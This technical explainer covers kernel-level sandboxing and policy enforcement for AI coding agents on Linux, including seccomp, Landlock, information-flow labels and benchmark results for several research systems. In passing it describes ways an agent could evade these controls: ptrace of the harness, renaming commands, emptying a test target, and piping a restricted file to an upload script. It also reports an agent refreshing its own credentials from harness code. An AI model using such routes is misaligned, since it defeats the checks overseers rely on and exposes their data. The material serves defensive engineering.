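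A command may still have other routes to the network. It can use a socket that the harness left open, so the harness should close its sockets in the child process. Both processes run as `ana`, so unless another rule prevents it, the command can also use `ptrace` or `process_vm_writev` to take control of the harness, which has no filter. A complete filter would refuse both calls too. Any web-browsing tool built into the harness would keep its network access.

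### Why a filter cannot judge a file name

When `rm` deleted release 41, it made 401 system calls. A filter on `rm` might have received these values for one of them:

```
call number   263 (unlinkat)
argument 1    4
argument 2    0x55d0c8a3f2a0
argument 3    0
```

The first argument is the number of a directory that `rm` has already opened. The second is the address where `rm` has stored the file's name, but a BPF filter cannot read memory at that address. Even if it could, the name alone would not be enough to identify the file, because it might be `app.js`, which is relative to directory 4.

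The filter could refuse call 263 completely, along with `unlink`, `rmdir` and the calls that rename files. `rm` could then no longer delete the release, but compilers could not remove their temporary files either, and `make clean` would stop working. Landlock or SELinux can instead restrict deletion by location.

Some calls unrelated to files raise the same difficulty. `clone` creates a process or thread, and its flags can also request new namespaces. These flags are in the first argument, where a filter can check them. The newer `clone3` keeps them in a structure in memory, which a filter cannot read. A sandbox library documented on Docs.rs therefore checks the flags of `clone` and blocks `clone3` entirely. Such a filter should return `ENOSYS`, the error for a call that the kernel lacks, because the standard C library then falls back to `clone`. If it returns `EPERM` instead, programs may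 be unable to start threads.

### Allowlists, denylists and build tools

An allowlist permits only the system calls it lists, while a denylist permits every call except those it lists. The Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists because a denylist needs an update whenever Linux gains a dangerous call.

Codex CLI's network filter had a gap of this kind. Its developers added the io_uring calls to the list in February 2026, although Linux had offered io_uring since 2019, according to the change history of *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026).

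Allowlists fail in a different way, by stopping legitimate programs. Programs usually make system calls through functions in the C library, and a library update can change which call a function makes. In version 2.26 of the GNU C library, for instance, the `open` function switched from the `open` system call to `openat`. After that upgrade, an allowlist that permitted `open` but not `openat` would have stopped compilers from opening any source file. A trial run helps to find the calls a program needs, but it misses those in rarely used parts of the code. The resulting failures can be hard to diagnose.

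A denylist also breaks development tools, though more predictably. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a sandbox for the commands that agents run, and its default filter is a denylist. The source code of Sandlock version 0.8.3 names 35 calls and refuses 12 more, for an older form of shared memory and messaging, unless the user allows them. Each group affects some ordinary work:

- Without `ptrace`, the debugger `gdb` and the tracing tool `strace` do not work.
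- Without `perf_event_open`, the profiler `perf` cannot count processor events.
- Without `unshare` and `mount`, a build tool that sandboxes its own steps may fail or run them unprotected.
- Without `shmget`, a test suite cannot start a temporary PostgreSQL database.

The same list shows how denylists become outdated as the kernel adds system calls. It blocks `mount` but not `fsopen`, `fsmount` or `move_mount`, which Linux added in version 5.2 as a second way to mount filesystems. A1 lacks the privileges to use them, so the omission is probably harmless here.

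For a coding agent, a denylist on top of Landlock is usually more practical, because nobody can predict which tools the agent will run. An allowlist suits a tool server with a fixed set of functions. A1's filter combines the two: it allows any call by default but permits only one address family.

### The race between checking and using

When a filter returns USER_NOTIF, the kernel suspends the call and sends its number and arguments to the supervisor, a separate process set up by the launcher. The supervisor is an ordinary program, so with suitable permissions it can open the calling process's memory through `/proc` and read the file name at the address in the argument, which the filter cannot do.

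The supervisor cannot make a safe decision just by reading the name. Suppose A1's programs should be able to open only files in the project. A program tries to open `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, and the supervisor reads that name, approves it and tells the kernel to continue. The kernel then reads the name again from the program's memory, where another thread of the same program may have overwritten it with the path of a different file. The kernel would then use a path that the supervisor has not checked.

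This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. BPF filters avoid it because they never read the memory that an address points to. Landlock and SELinux avoid it because they check the file that the kernel has found.

The Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy" because of this race. A supervisor should let a call continue only if another mechanism would block it if its arguments changed after the check. For example, if Landlock already confines A1 to its project, swapping the file name doesn't let A1 reach files outside it.

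### Performing the call from a copy

The supervisor can avoid the race by performing the call itself. Suppose that A1 may connect only to the model vendor's server, and one of its programs calls `connect`:

1. The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address from the program's memory into its own.
3. It asks the kernel whether the call is still waiting. The program may have exited, in which case its process number could now belong to another program, or a signal may have interrupted the call.
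4. It compares its copy of the address with the list of permitted destinations.
5. If the destination is permitted, it obtains a duplicate of the program's socket and connects it, using the copied address.
6. It sends the result to the kernel, which returns it to the program.

The duplicate refers to the same socket, so the program now has a working connection. Nothing it writes to its own memory after step 2 can change where that connection goes. For a file, the supervisor would open it and place the open file in the program's file descriptor table.

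Linux kernel documentation recommends this copying before any policy decision, which implies that supervisors may make such decisions. This is consistent with the manual page's warning as long as the supervisor acts on the copy and does not tell the kernel to continue the call. Other sandboxes work similarly. Syd executes calls for the programs it confines. According to *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's OpenShell traps each socket call an agent makes and forwards it to a supervisor that opens the real connection.

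Security now depends on the supervisor as well as the kernel. Salaün objects to such designs because the supervisor has to reproduce the kernel's behaviour and state, and any mismatch can become a vulnerability. For example, if a program tries to open `../notes.txt`, the supervisor must work out the program's current directory and follow symbolic links exactly as the kernel would. The supervisor also makes connections with its own permissions, so A1's Landlock rules do not apply to them. A mistake in step 4 would therefore let A1 misuse the supervisor's permissions, a problem Hardy called the confused deputy.

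If the supervisor crashes, calls that need it fail with an error rather than going ahead unchecked. However, if A1 can add its own filter, it can make a call fail without notifying the supervisor, because ERRNO ranks above USER_NOTIF. The call does no harm, but the supervisor has no record of the attempt.

### How Sandlock divides the work

Sandlock combines Landlock, a seccomp filter and a supervisor, and needs no root access, container image or virtual machine. Wang and Zheng designed it for developers' own machines, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute and a delay of several hundred milliseconds on each would be noticeable.

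Sandlock's main design rule is to settle each decision at the earliest point where it can do so safely. It gives the kernel the rules that are fixed before a command starts. Landlock enforces the rules on directories, TCP ports and communication between processes, and the seccomp filter refuses calls that no command should make. The supervisor handles what becomes known only during the run, such as the host a program connects to or the arguments of a program it starts. If none of these mechanisms can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

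Ana could start A1 with a command like this, with the vendor's real host name in place of the invented one:

```
sandlock run -r /usr -r /lib -r /lib64 -r /etc -w /tmp \
  -w /home/ana/project \
  --net-allow api.vendor.example:443 -- agent
```

`-r` makes a directory readable and `-w` makes it writable. Landlock alone could only limit A1 to port 443 on any host, but here the supervisor also restricts the host. Sandlock looks up the host's address once, at the start, so a later DNS change cannot redirect A1.

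Permission to reach a host can still be too broad, since one address may serve many customers, including an attacker. Sandlock can therefore send web traffic through a local proxy that checks the method, host and path of each request. The proxy can check encrypted requests only if A1's programs trust a certificate authority that Ana creates for it. Without that authority, Sandlock checks only the destination of encrypted traffic.

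The supervisor can also hold back changes to files by redirecting A1's writes and deletions in a chosen directory to a separate copy. Ana can inspect the result before she accepts or discards it. If the release directory had been protected this way, the 14:03 deletion would have appeared as a list of proposed deletions. Sandlock cannot undo a network request in the same way.

A policy callback is a program that can examine each new command and tighten the rules while A1 runs, for instance by removing network access once a test starts. Sandlock's supervisor cannot execute a program on another process's behalf, so it freezes every process that could alter the arguments until the check is over. Wang and Zheng caution that matching command names does not contain an attacker, who can rename a program. Sandlock's README still includes an example that blocks any command whose arguments contain `curl`.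 A1 could bypass this with a few lines of Python, so the callback is better used to change the network rules.

In Sandlock's threat model, a confined command may run an attacker's code or process an attacker's data. The kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that calls Sandlock are trusted. Kernel bugs, side channels, attackers with privileges on the machine and deliberate exhaustion of kernel resources are out of scope. A harness that uses Sandlock only for the commands it starts remains unconfined itself. Sandlock's limits on memory and processes depend on the supervisor counting calls, and Wang and Zheng regard the kernel's own resource controls as stronger against hostile programs. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

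By default, Sandlock does not start without Landlock version 6. More recent documentation for Sandlock (2026) describes settings that let it run on older kernels with individual protections missing.

### Sandlock's measurements

All the published measurements come from Wang and Zheng, who call their evaluation preliminary. Their comparison of start-up times covers several common ways to isolate a program:

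| Tool | How it isolates a program | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor | about 6 ms |
| bubblewrap, firejail | Namespaces and seccomp | about 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | about 100 ms |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel running as an ordinary program | about 200 ms |
| Docker without root | Container | about 300 ms |

The paper describes start-up tests only for Sandlock and Docker, with Docker running with root privileges. In the median of 20 runs of `/bin/echo` on a machine with a six-core AMD processor, Sandlock added about 5 ms, and Docker's total time was about 44 times Sandlock's. The other figures are rough. For example, an earlier description of Sandlock gave about 100 ms for gVisor, half the figure in the paper. Errors of that size would not eliminate Sandlock's advantage over Docker, but they might change the order of gVisor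 and Firecracker.

Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 simultaneous clients. It handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox. According to the README, Sandlock causes a slightly larger slowdown, with Redis running at 97.1% of its normal speed.

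Redis is a favourable test because it ran under fixed rules and most of its work did not involve the supervisor. When the supervisor had to send each network message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for a request to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

Software builds could slow down more. In Sandlock's published code, the filter sends every `openat` call to the supervisor, which substitutes its own versions of `/etc/hosts` and some files in `/proc`. A large compilation opens many thousands of files. Wang and Zheng report that `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but the paper gives no build times, so Ana would need to time her own build with and without Sandlock.

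The tests of protection are also limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file, connecting to a host not on the list and creating too many processes, and all ten gave the intended result. This confirms that the basic rules work as described, but none of the checks involved an attacker trying to exploit a race condition or deceive the supervisor, the attacks to which this kind of design is most vulnerable.

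## Enforcing rules that depend on what the agent did earlier

Ana has two rules for A1 that no check on a single system call can enforce. A1 must run the tests before it commits code, and nothing from `customers.csv`, a file of real customer records that some tests read, may reach the network. A1 needs to run `git commit`, read that file and connect to its model vendor, so SELinux, Landlock and seccomp must allow all three. Whether a commit or connection breaks a rule depends on what A1 did earlier, so the system has to keep some record of the session.

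### How common such rules are

Many projects give coding agents written instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. *ActPlane* reports a study of these files in 64 popular repositories in May 2026. Of the 2,116 statements in the files, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The others described the project, for example by naming its programming language.

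About 17% of the 1,361 policies concern only how the agent reasons or writes, and an operating system cannot check those. The other 83% have effects that software on the machine can observe:

- 38% concern the contents of files, such as which keyword to use when declaring a variable. A tool that checks source code suits these better than a kernel does.
- 29% concern a single event, such as a push to the main branch.
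- 16% depend on earlier events, as both of Ana's rules do. Such policies appear in 81% of the repositories.

Many of the observable policies are too vague to enforce as written. For example, an instruction to run the full test suite may not name the command. Only 26.4% of the policies specify every command and path. For another 64.2%, someone has to find the missing details in the repository, and the remaining 9.4% depend on the task, such as whether the user has approved an update. The fully specified share is even smaller among policies that can be enforced in the kernel, because most of the fully specified policies concern file contents. The study's percentages imply that only about 80 of the 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce are complete as written.

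A language model extracted and classified the statements, and human reviewers confirmed a sample of 100. The selection favoured projects about AI agents, so the proportions may differ in a company's own repositories.

### A rule that remembers earlier events

ActPlane enforces its rules with eBPF, a way to load checked programs into the Linux kernel to observe or refuse operations. These programs can keep records between one operation and the next. In ActPlane's policy language, Ana's rule about tests could look like this:

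```
source AGENT = exec "agent"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
    unless after exec "make" "test" exits 0 since write "**/*.c"
  because "No passing test run since the last edit. Run make test."
```

The first line gives the harness a label, which every process it starts inherits. When `make test` finishes with exit status 0, the kernel records that A1 may commit. Any later write to a C file cancels this permission. If A1 tries to commit without it, ActPlane kills `git`, and the harness passes the reason to the model. Other rules can use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends the model a message.

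The rule also catches a `git commit` inside a script, where a check on tool calls might inspect only the script's name. But like Sandlock's check on command names, it fails if A1 does the same work in Python, using a library that writes to the repository directly. A1 could also empty the `test` target in the Makefile, after which `make test` would succeed without testing anything. This kind of rule helps with an agent that forgets an instruction, but not with one that tries to get around it.

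### Following data from a file to the network

The rule about `customers.csv` calls for information-flow control, which tracks data from where a program reads it to where it may be sent. The system labels the source and copies the label to everything the data may have influenced.

The monitor that Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe does this with very little state. Before a task starts, a person assigns one of three actions to each listed file or directory. `allow` adds no restriction, `deny` refuses access, and `no_egress` lets the task read the file but then bars the reading process from the network. Each task has a number from 0 to 63. For every process, file and pipe involved, the kernel keeps a state with two parts, ⟨L, E⟩. L is the set of tasks that have influenced it, and E is a single bit, which is 1 if its data must not leave the machine. Two states combine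 by a join:

⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∪ L₂, E₁ or E₂⟩

Joining two states produces a state that includes every task from either one, with E set to 1 if either E was 1. When a process writes to a file or pipe, the kernel joins the process's state into that of the file or pipe, and it joins them in the other direction when the process reads. A child process starts with its parent's state.

Suppose A1 is task 5 and Ana has marked `customers.csv` as `no_egress`. A planted instruction makes A1 run `cat customers.csv | python3 upload.py`, and the script connects to an attacker's server before it reads any input.

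| Event | State of `cat` | State of the pipe | State of `python3` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs start | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ | ⟨{}, 0⟩ | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ |
| `python3` connects to the server | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ | ⟨{}, 0⟩ | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ |
| `cat` opens `customers.csv` | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ | ⟨{}, 0⟩ | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ |
| `cat` writes to the pipe | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ | ⟨{5}, 0⟩ |
| `python3` reads from the pipe | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ | ⟨{5}, 1⟩ |

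When `python3` then tries to send the data, its E is 1, so the kernel returns `EPERM`. The script never opened `customers.csv`, and it made its connection while E was still 0. A monitor that checked only file access and new connections would have missed the upload, so ContractWarden also checks every send.

These rules can also cut A1 off from its own model. If the tests read `customers.csv` and the harness collects their output through a pipe, the harness acquires E = 1 and its next request to the vendor fails. This happens even if the tests print only "passed", because the kernel cannot determine which bytes of output depend on the file. ContractWarden has no list of permitted destinations, so Ana cannot make an exception for the vendor. For an agent with a remote model, `no_egress` therefore suits only files that the agent rarely needs to read.

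The `deny` action does not have this problem. If the contract denies A1 access to `/srv/releases`, the 14:03 deletion fails, because `rm` inherits the state of task 5 whichever account it runs under. However, ContractWarden assumes that the task cannot become root.

### Attaching the rules before the agent starts

If a monitor attached its rules to A1 a tenth of a second after launch, A1 could use that time to read `customers.csv` and keep the contents in memory without acquiring E = 1. It could also start a background process that the monitor never registers. ContractWarden closes this gap in four steps:

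1. A launcher creates a child process, which waits before it runs any of the agent's code.
2. The launcher sends a privileged service the contract and a reference to the child. The reference belongs to this particular process and cannot pass to a later one that reuses its number.
3. The service checks the contract, loads the rules, attaches the initial state to the child and reads it back.
4. The launcher releases the child, which executes the harness.

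If any step fails, the child stays blocked. In ActPlane, rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts apply to the agent for the whole session, and any rules the agent adds later can only restrict it further.

### Why labels cause false refusals

No ordinary operation resets E to 0, so restrictions keep spreading throughout a session. Suppose a test program reads `customers.csv` and then writes a new `config.h`. The header file acquires E = 1 even if it contains nothing about customers. E = 1 then passes from the header to the compiler, then to the object files, and then to A2. As a result, A2 may be unable to download an unrelated package. If Ana removes the rule, the processes and files that already have the restriction keep it.

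Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it for groups of agents that pass results to one another. They generated thousands of random tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced a sensitive label, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Direct links reduced the spread but could not prevent it. The simulation counts every labelled call as a loss, although a real policy would still allow many of them, so it probably overstates the loss.

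Older information-flow systems allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, describes two kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. On the build server, a small program that A1 cannot modify might confirm that a test report contains only counts of passes and failures, and clear the report's label. ContractWarden has no such mechanism yet. Cui and colleagues argue that the mechanism must stay outside the task's control, because otherwise A1 could declare the customer records safe.

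Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the rest. In tests with a small language model as the agent, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. That miss rate may be acceptable for reducing approval prompts, but hardly for protecting customer records.

A system could also start a new record of the agent's actions with each user prompt, as the monitoring tool in *AgentLoupe* (2026) does. For enforcement, this is safe only if the model's context is cleared too. Otherwise A1 could read `customers.csv` in response to one prompt and send the contents in response to the next, when the system no longer has a record of the read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system for controlling tool calls. SEAgent therefore clears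 both its own record and the model's context after each round. A separate memory component restores the earlier results that a new request needs, together with their history.

Labels also block fewer legitimate actions when the policy considers more than secrecy. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for agents that records who may read the data and whether anything untrusted has influenced it. One of its example policies allows a request if the destination may read the data or if nothing untrusted was involved. Under that policy, A1 could upload a confidential file at Ana's request, but if it had already read a stranger's web page, it would need her approval.

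Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee that an action is safe. The sandbox required 5.8 times as many approvals per completed task as Flowsh on 17 office-style tasks, and 22.5 times as many on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. However, agents using Flowsh had a completion rate 7.9 percentage points lower on the office-style tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh also sometimes labels too much. For instance, it counts a file as read if a program opens it for reading but never reads its contents.

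### Tests of ActPlane and ContractWarden

The main test of ActPlane used 38 rules from 15 of the repositories. For each rule, a coding agent produced two sessions that complied and three that broke it: one openly, one through a script, and one through a file that looked harmless. The testers replayed these 190 sessions under several controls and let an agent continue for up to five steps. They counted an outcome as correct if the agent began to comply after breaking a rule, or if the control did not interfere with a compliant agent.

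| Control | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that reviews tool calls | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Information-flow control on tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The three controls on tool calls missed almost every violation hidden in a harmless-looking file. The two versions of ActPlane detected nearly the same share of violations, 75% and 77%, and differed mainly in how often agents then complied. Agents complied in 31% of cases after a generic refusal and in 98% after an explanation. For an administrator who cares only whether the action went through, the detection rate is the relevant measure, and the explanations made little difference to it.

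The second test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that require something harmful, such as leaking credentials or wiping a configuration. Before each task, a language model wrote rules based on the task description. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the harmful operation in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The result tells us more about harmful requests than about planted instructions, because an instruction hidden in a web page would not appear in the task description used to write the rules.

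Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties. For example, a process can send data before it reads a restricted file but not afterwards, and a new process does not inherit the state of an earlier one that had the same process ID. They ran each test 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. Repeating the tests guards against passes that depended on lucky timing between processes, but it does not cover more situations. None of the tests involved a real agent or an attacker looking for new ways around the rules.

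They also ran ActPlane once on each property. It passed nine and failed three, and the other seven results were partial, unsupported or not comparable. The properties came from ContractWarden's own goals, so the results don't rank the systems in general. One gap matters for Ana. ActPlane did not check data when it was sent, so `upload.py`, which connects first and reads later, could send out the customer records.

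### Why the overhead figures disagree

| Workload | Slowdown with ActPlane | Slowdown with ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed agent session, 32 rules | 1.9% | not tested |
| Build of the Linux kernel, 32 rules | 6.5% | not tested |
| Build of the Linux kernel, 100 rules | up to 8.4% | not tested |
| Repeated file reads, virtual machine | 33% to 61% | 12% to 13% |
| Repeated file reads, physical machine | 137% to 179% | 36% to 62% |

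The first three rows come from *ActPlane* and the last two from Cui and colleagues, who measured a slowdown for ActPlane roughly 20 times as large. The results are compatible because the workloads differ so much. A kernel build mostly compiles code, and an agent session mostly waits for the model. The file test does almost nothing except open, read and close files, so a small delay on each operation accounts for most of the running time.

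ActPlane's own measurements of single calls are consistent with this. Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane, 1.24 microseconds with one rule loaded (an increase of 114%), and 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules. The percentage increases are higher on the physical machine because it reads files much faster, so the same added work is a larger share of the total time.

The 6.5% figure is the better guide to how much ActPlane would slow Ana's builds. A search through thousands of small files would slow down more. ContractWarden's overhead on a complete build is unknown, though it should be well below its figures for file reads. ActPlane's figures also exclude the time spent handling violations, because no rule took effect during the measurements.

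ContractWarden can slow Ben's programs even if he runs no agent. In a separate test, loading it slowed repeated file reads by 8% to 14% for a program that was not under any contract.

### What a monitor of tool calls can see

SEAgent applies mandatory access control to tools instead of files. An administrator labels each tool, for example by whether it returns personal data and whether it writes to an outside service. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Its policy language borrows from SELinux, and a rule against sending personal data outside could look like this:

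```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.privacy=="PERSONAL" AND B.object=="EXTERNAL" AND B.action=="WRITE"
```

The rule blocks a call to tool B if information from tool A may have reached it by any route. Unlike SELinux, SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, so a forgotten rule or a wrong label can let through a call that should be blocked. Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent blocked every attack in their tests, and that agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it.

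Tool calls contain details that the kernel never receives. When A1 sends an email through a tool, the call includes the recipient and the text, but the kernel handles only an encrypted connection to a mail service, which looks the same whether the message goes to Ben or to a stranger. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that can use such details together with earlier messages, approvals and tool results. For example, it can enforce a rule that blocks an email to an outside address if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret one.

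On AgentDojo, which tests agents against planted instructions, adding FORGE to a prompting-based defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter information-flow policy gave about the same security but let agents complete only 33.2% of the ordinary tasks.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee enforcement if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and has an accurate record of what influenced that action. Both conditions are hard to meet when the agent has a shell tool. When A1 runs `python3 build.py`, the monitor intercepts one tool call, but the script may read `customers.csv`, start other programs and open a connection. SEAgent can label the shell as a whole, but a label strict enough to block the most dangerous command would also block harmless ones.

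Flowsh connects the two levels by passing labels between the harness and the shell. The harness sends the label of the model's context with each command. Flowsh adds the labels of the files and network sources that the command uses, and returns the combined label with the output. The harness can then apply this label to the next email or web request. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so they will still be available in a session that Ana starts tomorrow.

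### Tether: checking effects before they become real

A command's effects are hard to predict from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command before checking it, and keeps its file changes in a separate copy, as Sandlock can. It also traces the system calls and holds outgoing requests at a local proxy. From the trace it infers a series of simpler actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file to this host", and compares them with a policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether applies the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

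Suppose A1 uploads `report.txt` to a public website, then runs `cp customers.csv report.txt`, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first because the report is public, labels the report as sensitive when A1 makes the copy, and refuses the second upload.

The policy engine is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy they tested, for action sequences of any length. One is that if a session starts without secret data, nothing the policy labels secret can enter the agent's context. The proofs do not cover the translation of system calls into actions, where a missed call would make the engine's record of events wrong. In early tests, an agent told to evade Tether succeeded in 40% of its attacks, partly because the tracer overlooked hard links,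 which are additional names for the same file. After repairs, the rate fell to zero.

In recorded sessions from two benchmarks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 4.7% of 1,590 harmless sessions. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions. With Tether's policy written into its instructions, Auto Mode interrupted 3.5% of the harmless sessions but stopped fewer of the attacks (89.2%).

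Tether's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy using sessions from the benchmarks and counted only sessions whose every action Tether could trace and interpret. This excluded background processes and databases, although Tether can refuse them altogether. It also excluded attacks whose harm lies in the meaning of a permitted change, such as a deliberate bug in a file that A1 may edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that such attacks make up 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, and say that no formal monitor can stop them.

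Tether is also prone to label creep. In 17 of its 74 false alarms, the agent had opened a secret or sensitive file, often with a broad search such as `grep -r`, and Tether treated the agent as having read the contents. Tether's tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, so everyday use would require a faster one.

### Who writes the rules

ActPlane lets the agent write rules because the agent knows, for instance, which command runs the tests. A language model translated all 607 enforceable policies into rules that compiled, at a cost of about 3 cents each, against an estimated 11 dollars for an engineer. However, a rule can compile and still be wrong. Rules that were too broad were involved in 17 of the 18 compliant sessions that ActPlane disturbed, and rules that were too narrow let violations through. When the model saw the missed violations and revised its rules once, detection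 rose from 77% to 95%. About two thirds of the translated clauses only notify the agent and would not stop a violation.

An agent can also write its rules after reading an attacker's text, and Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that the text may then shape the rules. Rules loaded before the session would still hold, but a compromised A1 could write none of its own. Their system, Argus, derives its policy from the user's request and protects that policy from later content. Across four models, it stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, so a policy from a trustworthy source can still miss many attacks.

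In ContractWarden a model may propose the contract, but a person has to confirm the action for every listed file, so planted text cannot become policy directly. The person may still choose badly, and Cui and colleagues did not test how well people choose. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. People are more likely to read a short list that they confirm once, before the session, than prompts that they answer all day.

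On the build server, who writes a rule can depend on how much harm a bad one would do. If A1 writes a poor rule about running tests, Ana can revert the resulting bad commit, but she may permanently lose data if it writes a poor rule for `customers.csv`. The administrator should therefore write the rules for customer data, keys and `/srv/releases` and load them before any session starts, and A1 can add its own rules about how to work on the project.

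## Combining the controls and testing them

Each of the kernel controls described so far leaves a different gap. The administrator has to make them work together, decide whether A1 also needs a container or virtual machine, and test the result.

### Controls that interfere with each other

Two of the earlier arrangements for A1 break when the administrator uses SELinux and Landlock at once. The SELinux policy moves A1 into `agent_t` when the harness starts, but the Landlock launcher has already set `no_new_privs` by then. Under that attribute, SELinux does not make the move unless the policy separately permits it. The harness starts anyway, without an error, in `unconfined_t`. One more rule fixes this:

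```
allow unconfined_t agent_t : process2 nnp_transition;
```

The small publishing program also fails because, whatever SELinux domain it runs in, it inherits A1's Landlock domain, which excludes `/srv/releases`. The administrator can instead run the program as a service under `deploy` that A1 contacts over a Unix socket. The service provides a function for adding a release but none for deleting one. The launcher's rules must then allow A1 to connect to that socket.

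OpenShell, the open-source agent sandbox, applies its layers in a fixed order for similar reasons, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes. After some preparation, the process that will run the agent enters its own network namespace, where a proxy is the only way out. It then gives up root, applies Landlock and finally installs its main seccomp filter. It gives up root before applying Landlock because that step needs `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, and Landlock may block access to them. It installs the filter last because the filter blocks changing namespaces and adding further filters.

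### Choosing a boundary

In a process sandbox, A1 uses the same kernel as every other program on the server, so a bug in a permitted system call could expose Ben's files too. A gVisor container passes A1's system calls to a substitute kernel, so the host kernel handles far fewer of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine. Containers of this kind and virtual machines isolate A1 more strongly than a process sandbox, but they start more slowly and make it harder to share files and tools with the host.

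Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one product of each kind:

| Product | Boundary | What the agent can reach | Must the user judge commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, new for each session | That session's files | No |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Most files for reading, the workspace for writing, no network by default | Yes, for exceptions |
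| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders the user shares with it | No |

Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can tell what a shell command will do. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that does not depend on how they answer permission prompts.

The other consideration is possible harm. Superuser, an online magazine about open infrastructure, reports the view of people who work on Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. They consider a standard container acceptable for an agent that only summarises text, but want a stronger boundary for an agent whose actions affect the outside world.

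An administrator also has to decide how much of the agent to sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but its file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and local MCP servers run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore calls this sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work and recommends isolating the whole process. Red Hat also recommends isolating the whole agent on developers' laptops and on machines that build and release software, because those hosts hold real credentials. For platforms that serve many customers, it prefers to run only the tools in disposable sandboxes and keep the model's reasoning and the credentials outside.

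Microsoft chose the second arrangement for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. At first the harness, the agent's code and the credentials shared one machine. Microsoft reported in an August 2026 article that, in an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's access token expired and the agent obtained a new one using what it had read in the harness's source code. Microsoft then moved the agent's code and tools into a small virtual machine for each agent and kept the harness and the credentials outside. When a tool needs to log in somewhere, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with a real credential as the request leaves.

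Moving the harness out of the virtual machine gives up some security. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside the machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception. But Cowork could not respond if the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop to the host and left code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, where Cowork's boundary no longer limits them, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

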